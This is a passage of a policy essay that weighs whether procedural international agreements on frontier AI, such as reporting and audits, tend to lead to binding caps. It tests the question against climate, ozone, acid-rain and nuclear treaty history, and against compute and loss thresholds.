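Defenders can claim the episode as a success, because Amodei began with disclosure, watched the evidence and moved on to binding limits within about a year. Critics can answer that, by his own reckoning, governments were already late when he moved. They might add that he is now applying the same reasoning to stricter rules. He thinks the most powerful systems may eventually need much stricter rules, as nuclear materials do, but he advises against adopting them too early.

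The transparency laws did little to change Amodei's mind. California's took effect only in January 2026, and he pointed to the abilities of Anthropic's own model, which the company would have known about without any law. The episode is also a weak guide to treaties, because a legislature can bind a company that objects, while a treaty binds only the states that join. Amodei is also an interested party, since Anthropic would have to obey the rules he proposes and might find them easier to meet than its rivals would.

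### Inspectors, measurements and contacts

Some limits need very little administration. Chayes and Chayes gave the example of the Partial Test Ban Treaty. Only governments test nuclear weapons, and any government can refrain from testing them in the atmosphere. A duty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30% is much harder to carry out because the government has to change the behaviour of power companies and drivers, which takes laws, detailed regulations, technical judgement and money. A cap on frontier training is more like the duty to cut emissions because private companies do the training, although there are far fewer of them than drivers.

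Even rich and willing governments can fail at this. The United States and West Germany both controlled exports of sensitive nuclear technology, yet international inspectors found that Iraq's weapons programme had used suppliers in both countries. Reporting also takes skill. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals, only about half of its members had fully met their duty to report how much they consumed. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that needed technical help to do so.

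AI still lacks some very basic machinery for enforcing limits, such as verified reporting of how companies use their computing power. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a cap on the share of a company's computing power that goes into making its models more capable. The first component of their plan is regular disclosure by companies of how they use their computing power, checked by an independent auditor. In their illustration, a company that spends 64% of its computing power on capabilities research cuts that share to 19% and uses more for customers and for other research, such as safety work. An auditor could not enforce that cut without being able to verify the original 64%.

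Somebody also has to decide what counts as capabilities research. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) looked for a definition that experts would apply consistently and companies could not evade by relabelling their work. In doubtful cases, they would rather restrict some harmless work than exempt work that speeds up AI progress.

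Procedural work is useful whether or not governments later adopt a cap. If they do, the auditors and definitions are ready, and if they don't, the audited figures still give some warning of how fast companies are moving.

Critics can accept nearly all of this and still ask why the limit has to wait. Larsen and Dean propose disclosure and the cap together, and in November 2026 they were estimating the effect of a cap that would start in January 2027. Governments could also begin with a crude limit that requires less measurement. Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities research. They prefer a narrower definition, partly so that companies can still use computing power for safety work, but the broad one would be easier to apply quickly.

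The capacity argument also depends on which procedures governments choose. Diplomats who run an alert line learn whom to call in an emergency, which is valuable, but they do not learn to count chips or audit a training run. The UN's scientific panel gives them no practice at those tasks either, and the Council of Europe's convention, which does require risk assessment, mostly exempts work before release. The argument is good for audits and inspections but much weaker for the AI agreements governments have made so far.

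### The danger of limiting the wrong thing

Amodei based his worry about badly aimed rules partly on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. If a company fixes a list of requirements for future models, he wrote, 95% of the compliance effort is likely to go to requirements that turn out to matter very little, and some of the biggest risks will not be on the list. Anthropic could rewrite its policy, but a law is harder to rewrite, and changing a treaty may require every party's agreement.

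Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, say one reason states choose soft law is this kind of doubt about whether today's rules will suit tomorrow. But an agreement can include limits and still be flexible. Koremenos and colleagues distinguish escape clauses, which let a state deal with an unexpected shock while the rule stays in place, from provisions for renegotiating the agreement itself. Commodity agreements typically expire after five to seven years, and the members then have to negotiate new terms. The Antarctic Treaty gave its parties thirty years to learn from experience, during which they could change it only unanimously. After that, any party could press for renegotiation under majority rule.

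The compute threshold is a good test of the argument because many proposals for AI limits rely on one. Regulators like compute because developers have to plan it in advance and large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. In 2023 the Biden administration required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and California's SB 53 uses the same number to define a frontier model.

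Suppose governments had turned that number into a cap at the start of 2026. Kaplan reported in December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations, so the cap would have allowed them.

On the online forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called the disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. These agreements assume that inspectors can watch every cluster large enough to be dangerous, which may include a growing number of smaller clusters. Another member pointed out that Kaplan's statement covered only "most" of the models, so the strongest ones may have used more compute. If so, a cap at 10^26 would have stopped the leading models but missed those just behind them.

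Loss avoids part of this problem, because a developer that trains more efficiently will reach a lower loss. A commenter from METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, made that point in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes. But loss measures only the first stage of training. It doesn't capture how much models improve in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when they learn to solve science problems and write code.

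Developers could also manipulate the measure, according to *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). The paper notes that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text less well, so its loss would understate its capability.

Despite these flaws, Larsen and colleagues concluded that a limit on loss for at least the next few months would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing AI development. A limit with gaps can still provide more time, and critics who expect a short takeoff care more about time than about precision. Defenders who do not expect the harm to be irreversible will worry more about the drawbacks of a badly targeted limit.

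The compute example also offers defenders limited support, because procedural rules need thresholds too. A duty to report training runs above 10^26 operations would have missed the same Claude models as a cap at that level. Amodei's own plan for mandatory testing applies only above a compute threshold. The example also doesn't rule out a lower cap. MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 operations, a hundred times lower, would almost certainly have covered all the year's leading models, though it would have hindered AI research far more.

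Whaling is an older example of a badly chosen limit. Chayes and Chayes mention that the parties to the whaling convention complied fully with their quotas, and the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. Defenders can take this as a warning that a mistaken limit creates false confidence. But a duty to report the catch, with no quota at all, would probably not have saved more whales.

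Uncertainty also weakens the defence. Koremenos and colleagues predict that states will want more power to block decisions when they are unsure about the future, because a veto protects them from surprises. The same doubt that leads governments to prefer a flexible start may lead them to insist on the vetoes that later prevent escalation.

The argument does not apply to some limits. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons does not depend on a numerical threshold that better algorithms could make obsolete, so the fear of choosing the wrong one is no reason to delay the ban.

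### Whether reporting changes what governments want

Unwilling governments may start with procedure because it is feasible, but feasibility does not explain why they would ever go further. Defenders argue that habit would lead them to do so.

Chayes and Chayes thought governments keep most of their treaty commitments partly because of how bureaucracies work. Officials don't have time to reconsider every commitment, so they follow the existing rule, and anyone who wants to break it has to persuade the others. Negotiations can also change a government's view of its own interests. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the US State Department had to clear its position with nine other government bodies, including NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency, each of which had its own idea of what the country needed.

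A yearly report on AI training could work in a similar way. Some officials in Washington and Beijing would be responsible for collecting the figures and some company employees for producing them, and people in both groups would notice if the figures became alarming. The exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic is a small example of such a norm beginning to form, since one company's disclosure drew a matching one from its rival within weeks. So far the norm covers only publishing, and neither company has promised to stop at any particular level.

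The boldest example in Chayes and Chayes is human rights. Governments on both sides of the Cold War signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which contained human rights provisions but had no legal force. Chayes and Chayes argue that the authority of this and other human rights agreements was an important catalyst for the revolutions of the 1980s in Eastern Europe and Latin America. If they are right, weak commitments can eventually have very large effects. But the Eastern European revolutions came fourteen years after Helsinki, and a short takeoff would not allow that much time.

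Downs and colleagues doubt that good behaviour under light duties would survive heavier ones. They illustrate this with two countries that each charge tariffs of 100% and sign a treaty to cut them by the same percentage. Each country can gain for a while by breaking the treaty, so the other has to be able to punish it by withdrawing its own cuts for a certain number of periods. In simplified form, a country keeps to the treaty if:

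One-off gain from cheating ≤ gain from the treaty per period × (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ)

Here n is the number of periods the punishment lasts, and δ is how much a benefit one period from now is worth today. With δ at 0.95, the value the three scholars chose, the sum in brackets is about 1.85 for a punishment of two periods and 19 for a permanent one. As tariff cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from the treaty. In their example, two periods of punishment are enough to support a cut of 5%, but even permanent punishment cannot support a cut of more than about 37%.

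A duty to report resembles the 5% cut, because a government has little to gain by breaking it. Years of punctual reports would therefore reveal little about whether the same government would obey a cap that its rivals might secretly exceed. Chayes and Chayes themselves presented the general tendency of states to comply only as a useful assumption, which nobody could confirm or refute with evidence.

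States can add enforcement as their commitments deepen, as they did in trade. Under GATT, the trade agreement that preceded the World Trade Organization, a government could veto a ruling against it. When states agreed to larger cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they also made rulings and permission to retaliate automatic unless every member rejected them. A procedural AI agreement could develop the same way, but its members would have to agree on penalties as well as a cap.

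Habit could also weaken the defenders' case. If governments report larger training runs every year and nothing follows, officials may come to see the growth as normal. And regular contact may not be what leads states to cooperate more deeply. Downs and colleagues judged that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had done more for international cooperation than all efforts at dispute resolution and enforcement combined. On that view, a reporting agreement would probably need some outside event, such as a serious accident or a change of government in Washington, before its members turned it into a cap.

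## The climate record since 1992

The climate talks are the most familiar evidence for the objection. Governments signed a framework convention in 1992 and have met almost every year since 1995, yet the world now emits over 50% more greenhouse gas than it did in 1990. In *After Paris*, Perlo (2025) applies this history to the international AI summits. Perlo describes climate negotiations that produced fruitless talk in Berlin, empty promises in Kyoto and an agreement in Paris that did too little, too late, and warns that there is no time to repeat this process with AI.

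The climate regime escalated to legally binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which capped the emissions of most developed countries, so it is wrong to say that the climate treaties never contained binding cuts. Governments later retreated from this approach, replacing the caps with targets that each country picks for itself.

### Five years from reports to caps

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change opened for signature in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its members have binding procedural obligations to compile inventories of their emissions and report on their climate policies. Developed countries also accepted the aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. But the negotiators worded this aim so loosely that a country could miss it without breaking the law, and several did.

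The European Community had pushed for a firm commitment to the 1990 level, and the United States refused. This is a problem for critics who think procedure displaces limits, because the United States, then the largest emitter, had rejected a limit before it signed the framework.

Unlike today's AI agreements, the convention required its members to review, at their first conference, whether the developed countries' aim was adequate. They met in Berlin in 1995, decided that it was not, and agreed to negotiate numerical targets by 1997. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, was procedural, since it restricted nobody's emissions. Under it, the talks would create no new commitments for developing countries.

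Perlo therefore judges the Berlin meeting too harshly, and the same article credits it with helping to bring about the Kyoto Protocol. Governments also agreed to limits at Kyoto four years before 2001, the year to which Perlo dates an extremely strong consensus on the human causes of climate change. This counts against the idea that governments must finish learning before they can accept a limit.

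The Kyoto Protocol gave most developed countries a binding cap on emissions for 2008–12, averaging about 5% below 1990 levels. A country that exceeded its cap had to make up the excess in the next period, plus a 30% penalty. The protocol could take effect only after 55 states had ratified it, including developed countries responsible for 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

The US Senate opposed the promise to developing countries. In July 1997 it voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that capped American emissions without also setting limits for developing countries over the same period. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol but never asked the Senate to approve it, and George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. China, which had no cap under the protocol, ratified it in 2002. The protocol came into force only in February 2005, after Russia had ratified it. The United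 States had promised a 7% cut, according to Inside Climate News' *Rich Nations’ Greenhouse Gas Cuts Canceled Out by Imported Goods*, but its emissions rose by 17% between 1990 and 2008.

Some countries that had accepted caps also lost interest. Canada, whose emissions were far above its cap, announced its withdrawal in 2011. In Doha in 2012 the remaining members agreed on a second round of caps for 2013–20, averaging 18% below 1990 levels, but Japan and Russia stayed out. According to Nguyen, Ngo and Tiwari's *International environment agreements and emissions reduction* (2026), the Doha Amendment came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

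### Back to targets that states choose

In Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to negotiate a successor to Kyoto that would cover the United States and the large developing emitters. Instead, a group of leaders including Barack Obama and China's premier, Wen Jiabao, wrote a short accord under which each country would list its own target. A handful of states objected, so the full conference took note of the accord without adopting it. The accord had no legal force, but China and India put forward targets under it, which Kyoto had never required them to do.

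The Paris Agreement of 2015 turned that arrangement into a treaty, with new targets due every five years. The United States made sure that states had no duty to meet them. On the last day of negotiations, American officials found "shall" in a clause on developed countries' targets, where they had expected "should". A binding target might have needed the Senate's consent, so the organisers changed the word to "should" as a technical correction, and the United States joined.

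Many states have neglected even the procedural duty. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, report that 95% of countries missed the February 2025 deadline for submitting new targets. In January 2026 the United States completed its second withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and announced that it would also leave the 1992 convention.

The latest conferences have produced little that restricts emissions. In Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, governments called for more money to help poor countries adapt to climate change, but they could not agree on a plan for moving away from fossil fuels. The Brazilian hosts promised to draw up a voluntary plan.

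The 2026 conference in Antalya, Turkey, ended on 22 November without an overall political decision. *COP31 climate change conference* (European Parliament Research, 2026) reports that this had not happened since 2009. It says that oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any reference to fossil fuels, and that more than 130 parties then refused to adopt a text without one. Chatterjee and Kung (2026) blame the EU instead in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*. They write that many developing countries would have accepted the text despite its weaknesses, and that the EU had threatened to walk out.

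The accounts agree that any large bloc could stop the others. The convention's members have never adopted a voting rule, so they decide by consensus under rules of procedure that are still in draft. In Antalya they failed to reach consensus on how they make decisions and put the question on next year's agenda. Several items passed, but Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) describes some of the main ones as "fairly limited or procedural". Outside the formal talks, about 80 countries signed a voluntary pledge to get 35% of their final energy from electricity by 2035.

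| Step | Procedural part | Substantive part |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention, 1992 | Binding duty to compile inventories and report | Non-binding aim for developed countries |
| Berlin Mandate, 1995 | Decision to negotiate targets by 1997 | None |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 (in force 2005) | Binding duty to report emissions in detail | Binding caps for developed countries that ratified |
| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | Non-binding promise to list a target and report | Non-binding targets |
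| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Binding duty to submit targets and report | Targets that states have no duty to meet |
| Belém, 2025, and Antalya, 2026 | Decisions on finance and institutions | Voluntary pledges outside the talks |

### Which states met a ceiling

The members of the European Union built on the 1992 convention, going from reports to binding caps backed by European law, including a carbon market that began in 2005. Neither the United States nor China has ever had a binding international cap on its emissions. They are the world's two largest emitters and the two countries that matter most for frontier AI.

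The record therefore supports the ceiling claim on the point most important to critics' argument, though not quite for the reason they usually give. In the 1990s, the members reviewed their commitments on schedule, found them too weak and adopted caps two years later, so reporting did not make them complacent. The trouble arose because the members had decided in advance who would be exempt, and because the US Senate had said plainly what it would reject. Perlo similarly argues that Kyoto's negotiators were too optimistic about ratification.

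Kyoto also extends the critics' second premise, that escalation needs fresh consent. Its caps expired in 2012, so governments had to consent again just to keep them. By then, countries with caps were competing against countries without them, and several declined to renew theirs. An expiry date would make a badly aimed AI limit easier to correct, as defenders want, but the limit's supporters would have to win the same argument again every few years.

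Counting from 1992, the convention's members took five years to adopt caps, thirteen to bring them into force and sixteen to reach the first year in which they applied. The slowest stage was the eight years between adoption and entry into force, when negotiators had already agreed on the limit.

### What the caps achieved

Emissions in the countries with Kyoto targets fell by 22%, against a target of 5%, according to UN figures that Nguyen and colleagues cite. Much of that fall came from the collapse of industry in Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours after 1990 rather than from the protocol. The collapse left those countries with caps well above their emissions. Researchers therefore have to estimate what emissions would have been without the protocol to judge its effect.

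Countries that accepted Kyoto caps may have been planning to cut emissions anyway. Aichele and Felbermayr (2011), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, therefore used membership of the International Criminal Court to isolate the part of Kyoto membership that did not reflect a country's existing plans for its emissions. Countries that joined the court, which tries people for war crimes, were also more likely to take on Kyoto caps, but joining it should have no effect of its own on emissions.

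They then compared average emissions in 1997–2000 with those in 2004–07, in countries with and without caps. Their 40 countries produced over 80% of the world's carbon dioxide. Taking on a Kyoto cap reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7%. But Aichele and Felbermayr also calculated each country's carbon footprint, which counts the emissions caused by what its residents consume and invest in:

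Footprint = domestic emissions + emissions from making its imports − emissions from making its exports

The footprints did not shrink. Suppose a country that emits 100 units closes a steelworks, cuts its emissions to 93, and imports steel whose production emits 7 units abroad. Its footprint is still 100. Economists call this carbon leakage. In the working paper, net imports of carbon rose by 17 percentage points relative to domestic emissions. *Kyoto and the carbon footprint of nations* (2012), the journal version, puts the rise at 14 points and concludes that Kyoto had at best no effect on worldwide emissions.

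That conclusion may be too harsh. The data end in 2007, a year before the caps began to apply, so the study measured only how countries prepared for them. China also joined the World Trade Organization just before most countries ratified Kyoto, so some of the extra imports would have come anyway. Comparing countries with and without caps removes that effect only if it was equally strong in both groups.

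Maamoun (2019), in *The Kyoto protocol*, used a different method and also arrived at about 7%. In an interview with Climate Foresight, *Yes, it was a success*, Maamoun explains the method using Germany. Nobody can observe Germany without Kyoto, so Maamoun built a "synthetic Germany", a weighted average of countries that had no cap but resembled Germany in income, industry and population. The gap between real and synthetic emissions is the estimate of the protocol's effect. The estimate covers only emissions inside the ratifying countries, so it cannot rule out leakage, which Maamoun counts among the protocol's flaws.

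Almer and Winkler, in *Analyzing the effectiveness of international environmental policies*, applied a similar method to the major emitters with caps and found very little evidence of any reduction. Maamoun replies that Kyoto was a collective effort, so its effect should appear in the group as a whole. The two results can be reconciled, because a 7% effect could be hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations in a single economy and still show up in an average of many.

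The newest of these studies, by Nguyen and colleagues, covers 197 countries from 1990 to 2020 and accounts for their different ratification dates. It finds that ratifying Kyoto reduced carbon dioxide emissions, while the effect of the Doha Amendment is unclear. But it counts China as affected from 2002, although China had no cap, so it tests the effect of joining the protocol more than that of a limit.

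The caps probably cut emissions slightly in the countries that had them, and leakage undid some or all of the benefit. This is a problem for critics who want binding limits from the start, because a limit that leaves out major producers can move the activity elsewhere. A cap on AI training in one group of countries could do the same if developers were able to rent chips in another.

### Emissions and projected warming

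Global greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2025, according to the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest *Emissions Gap Report*, summarised in Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change puts the 1990 total at about 38 billion tonnes. Growth has slowed from an average of 1.7% a year between 1990 and 2015 to 0.8% a year since. Over the past decade, 63 countries cut their combined emissions by 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion, according to UNEP's executive summary, republished in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

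Expected warming has fallen even as emissions have risen. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) says that projections for this century stood at 3–3.5°C when governments adopted the Paris Agreement. According to Tandon and Keating, the full 2025 report gives just below 4°C for the policies of the time. The lower range is close to what UNEP expected in 2015 if countries kept their first Paris pledges, which may explain the difference.

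Current policies now point to 2.8°C of warming. If countries met all their latest pledges, warming would still reach 2.6°C, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World falling ‘dangerously short’ on climate action*. A year earlier, UNEP's figure for pledges was 2.3–2.5°C. The most optimistic projection, in which countries also reach their long-term net-zero goals, has risen from 1.9°C to 2.1°C. Rogelj (2026), a climate scientist who contributed to the report, attributes this mainly to American policy reversals.

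UNEP has concluded that the world can no longer avoid exceeding 1.5°C of warming by a significant margin, at least temporarily. Emissions would have to fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 to keep the overshoot as small as is still possible, but the new pledges would cut them by 11–15% if fully met.

### Who gets credit for the lower forecast

Projected warming under current policies has fallen by about 1°C since 2015. Defenders of pledge and review want to credit the Paris process with this drop, and UNEP partly supports them. In its 2025 report, UNEP called the Paris Agreement "pivotal" in lowering projected warming and in spreading renewable energy policies and targets. Net-zero pledges now cover about 70% of global emissions, according to Health Policy Watch's *World on track for 2.8C warming as Paris Agreement overshoot now inevitable*. These pledges give investors a reason to expect less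 demand for coal.

The rival explanation is that clean energy became cheap and countries bought it for their own benefit. Solar and wind power have outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts since Paris, according to UNEP's 2026 summary. The 2025 report projected that China's emissions would peak that year because renewable generation was growing faster than demand for electricity. Solar panel prices were falling sharply well before 2015.

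The pledges also look shallow, in Downs and colleagues' sense. Turkey and Russia are on course to cut emissions faster than they have pledged. Rogelj observes that countries on track to meet their targets have typically set targets much weaker than current trends. UNEP judged in 2025 that the latest round of pledges had "barely moved the needle", and a third of that year's small improvement in the forecast came from changes in method.

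Cheap solar power also has political origins. In 2000 Germany passed a law that guaranteed generous prices for renewable electricity, and the resulting demand helped Chinese factories expand and cut costs. Germany had a Kyoto target at the time, although it also had other reasons for the law, such as replacing nuclear power. To the extent that climate treaties encouraged such policies, some of the credit for the lower forecast belongs to the period of binding caps rather than to pledge and review.

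Nobody is likely to divide the credit precisely. Researchers could compare Kyoto's capped countries with uncapped ones, but the Paris Agreement has no comparison group because almost every country joined it. It seems reasonable to think that Paris helped spread policies and expectations, while cheap technology accounted for much of the progress. Defenders can fairly say that real progress accompanied a weak agreement, but they can't credit the agreement with the whole degree.

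### How judges gave the Paris duties more content

States have less freedom to choose a weak target than the wording of the Paris Agreement suggests. On 23 July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave a unanimous advisory opinion on what states owe one another over climate change. Several large emitters had argued that each state could decide the content of its own target.

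The judges disagreed, relying on phrases that had seemed to be mere diplomatic language. Under the agreement, each new target is to go further than the last and reflect the state's "highest possible ambition", and the court treated these phrases as legal standards. A state must use due diligence in setting its target, and the standard is strict because the danger is so serious. The targets of all states together must be capable of meeting the temperature goal. Each state must then take measures that can reasonably be expected to achieve its target.

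The court also held that 1.5°C had become the main temperature goal, although the treaty's text gives more weight to staying "well below" 2°C. It relied partly on decisions that governments had made at later climate conferences. It also found that customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty, requires them to prevent significant harm to the climate. A state that has left the Paris Agreement therefore still has duties, and may owe compensation if it breaches them.

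The advisory opinion is good evidence for defenders that procedural duties can become stricter without a new negotiation. The evidence is limited, though, because advisory opinions are not binding and the judges did not set a numerical target for any state. The pledges that followed still fall far short of what is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C, and in Antalya, sixteen months after the opinion, governments could not agree on further guidance about what their targets should contain.

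In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The judges relied mainly on European human rights law, but they took the 25% figure from climate science and from what governments had acknowledged at the climate conferences.

The international route was slow, with the opinion coming more than nine years after Paris and 33 years after the framework convention. Law students in the Pacific began the campaign for it in 2019, Vanuatu took it up, and the UN General Assembly put the question to the court in March 2023. Judges also need text to interpret, and today's arrangements on frontier AI contain no shared goal like 1.5°C and no clause requiring each commitment to exceed the last. Negotiators could add both to a procedural agreement with little political difficulty, and the climate case suggests that these provisions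 might matter later.

### How well the comparison fits AI

Far fewer states would have to agree on AI than on climate. China, the United States and India together produced 48.9% of the world's greenhouse gases in 2025, based on the shares in *Global Greenhouse Gas emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (Gratton, 2026), so a deal among those three would leave about half of emissions uncovered. A deal between Washington and Beijing would cover most frontier training. Perlo makes the same point about the concentration of computing power, and doubts that India, Russia or Brazil will ever matter for AI as they do for emissions. A small group would avoid the difficulty of negotiating among many countries, as in the Antalya talks that collapsed. But China and the United States are the same two countries that never accepted a cap on emissions, and either could sink the deal alone.

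Limits are probably harder to agree on for AI than for carbon emissions, because countries would have to give up more. A country that closes a coal plant can run the same factories on solar power, which has become cheaper every year. A government that wants the most capable AI has no comparable substitute, because a capability limit restricts the very thing it wants. Military rivalry adds to the difficulty. Better AI may give a country an advantage in war, which emitting more carbon does not, and Perlo accepts that the climate talks never involved national security fears of this kind.

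The temptation to free-ride could be weaker for AI than for emissions. Each tonne of carbon does most of its damage outside the country that emits it, so every country is tempted to let others do the cutting. A developer that loses control of a powerful AI system endangers its own country as well as others. A government that came to believe in that danger would have a selfish reason to hold back even without a treaty, though its rivals' restraint would still matter to it.

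The climate timetable looks far too slow for AI unless takeoff is long. If governments signed a framework convention on AI in 2027 and then kept pace with the climate talks, they would adopt caps in 2032, bring them into force in 2040 and first apply them in 2043. They might move faster with fewer parties, or after a frightening accident. But the climate process took this long even though governments held a review on time and negotiators finished a protocol by their deadline.

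Five more years of emissions at the current level would raise peak warming by about 0.1°C, according to UNEP's 2026 summary. Some of the consequences, such as the loss of ice sheets, may be irreversible, but a late cut still prevents the next tenth of a degree. Late limits on AI would likewise still prevent further harm of many kinds, including fraud and most cyberattacks. But where the harm is an irreversible loss of control, waiting is more dangerous than the climate record suggests.

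Emissions are much easier to measure than AI capabilities. Governments can calculate most carbon dioxide from records of how much coal, oil and gas a country burns, and a tonne does the same harm wherever it comes from. Even so, UNEP's global total is uncertain by 5.5 billion tonnes either way, and the EU database that Gratton cites puts 2025 emissions at 55 billion tonnes, 3.4 billion below UNEP's figure. The nearest equivalents to the tonne for AI are training compute and loss, which track danger much less closely.

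The climate record gives defenders of procedural-first agreements some encouragement. The 1992 convention required governments to compile emissions inventories by common methods, and Kyoto's negotiators later wrote their caps in terms of those inventories. Comparable reporting on AI would start from a weaker base, because companies hold most of the data and no two governments have yet agreed on what to count.

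## Other treaties that began with procedure, and some that did not

Climate may be an unusually hard problem and so a poor guide to procedural-first agreements in general. States went from a procedural convention on the ozone layer to binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals in thirty months. Governments have also tried setting limits first, for nuclear and biological weapons, with mixed results.

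### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans, fridges and foam, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, letting through more ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. In the international talks of the early 1980s, it eventually joined Canada and the Nordic countries in asking others to do the same. The European Community offered only a cap on production capacity, which would have cost its companies little because they had capacity to spare.

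Neither side gave way, so the Vienna Convention of March 1985 contained no limit. Its members agreed to cooperate on research and monitoring and to exchange information. But the Vienna conference also asked the UN Environment Programme to continue talks on a protocol and aim for a signing conference in 1987. In September 1987, on schedule, governments adopted *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which required industrialised countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. It came into force on 1 January 1989.

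The Vienna Convention contributed very little as a treaty, since it came into force only on 22 September 1988, after states had already signed the limit (American Society of International Law, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1993). The mandate to keep negotiating did help, as did the 1986 workshops, where American and European experts compared their proposals without having to defend an official position.

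Several other things pushed governments the same way. Two months after the Vienna conference, British scientists reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments signed the protocol before anyone had proved that CFCs caused it. In the United States, an environmental group had sued the Environmental Protection Agency and obtained a deadline for a decision on new CFC rules. American producers preferred a worldwide limit to one that applied only to them, and in 1986 they publicly supported one. DuPont, the largest producer, said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The agency's economists estimated that cuts would be worth far more to the United States than they cost, even if no other country made any.

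The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to discourage countries from staying out, since those that did would lose customers. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force, and later had to stop importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators.

American interests and the prospect of substitutes probably explain most of the first cut, and the trade measures helped make membership almost universal. The procedural stage mainly saved time, which was possible because the largest producing country already wanted a limit, and that is not true of AI.

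### Tightening a limit without new ratification

An unusual clause in the Montreal Protocol also lets its parties tighten the controls on any chemical already on its list. They must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide. At first, that majority also had to represent a certain share of the parties' consumption; now it must include majorities of both developing and developed countries. The decision binds all parties, including any that voted against it. Under the wording reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, it normally takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice.

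The parties first used the clause in London on 29 June 1990, when they replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out of the main CFCs by 2000. That change came into force about eight months later, on 7 March 1991, according to *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They agreed on further adjustments on 7 December 1995, most of which bound every party from 5 August 1996, again about eight months later, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1996).

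At the same London meeting, the parties added new chemicals to the list. This needed an ordinary amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it and came into force in August 1992, seventeen months after the adjustments.

The Montreal Protocol's adjustment clause is the best counterexample to the premise that every stronger rule needs fresh consent. States consented once, when they joined, and could then be outvoted. But the treaty already limited CFCs, so no state had to accept that a majority might turn a duty to report into its first limit. A government that opposes any limit on AI would have good reason to refuse a clause that allowed this.

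### Acid rain in Europe

In the late 1960s Scandinavian scientists found that sulphur from power stations in other countries was acidifying their lakes and killing the fish. Norway and Sweden wanted cuts, but Britain and West Germany resisted. The Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution, which both sides signed in November 1979, therefore asked members to reduce air pollution only "as far as possible". It also supported a monitoring network that measured pollution across Europe and calculated how much each country sent to its neighbours.

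West Germany changed sides in 1982 after reports that its own forests were dying. In July 1985, 21 states signed a protocol in Helsinki that required them to cut sulphur emissions by at least 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. Britain, Poland and the United States did not sign.

By 1993 the members of the Helsinki protocol had together cut their emissions by more than half. But Britain had also cut its emissions by more than 30% without joining, and France was already replacing coal and oil with nuclear power. In a 2005 statistical study, Evan Ringquist and Tatiana Kostadinova found no effect of the protocol that they could distinguish from what its members would have done anyway. The protocol is therefore a clear example of escalation, but weak evidence that the limit changed behaviour.

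The monitoring was more useful for the second sulphur protocol, in 1994. That protocol gave each country its own target, based partly on how much acid the soils and lakes downwind could absorb. Negotiators could not have worked out these targets without years of shared measurements. The defenders' argument about learning fits this case well, although the better limits came fifteen years after the convention.

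### Nuclear weapons

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons began with limits. On 14 June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority own or control all dangerous nuclear work. The authority would have inspectors, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs once the system was in place. The Soviet Union wanted states to ban and destroy the bombs first and arrange inspections later.

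In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, and by 1963 the two countries had more than 30,000 warheads between them.

This failure is a problem for anyone who wants to hold out for a full ban on superintelligence. But a modest procedural agreement might not have done better in 1946, because the Soviet Union was already working on a bomb and would have had to let in inspectors while only the United States knew how to build one.

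The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between Washington and Moscow on 20 June 1963, and less than seven weeks later they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty with Britain. The hotline, a procedural measure, cannot have started the talks that led to this limit, because the two governments had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave them a reason to want both agreements, and the public was also worried about radioactive fallout.

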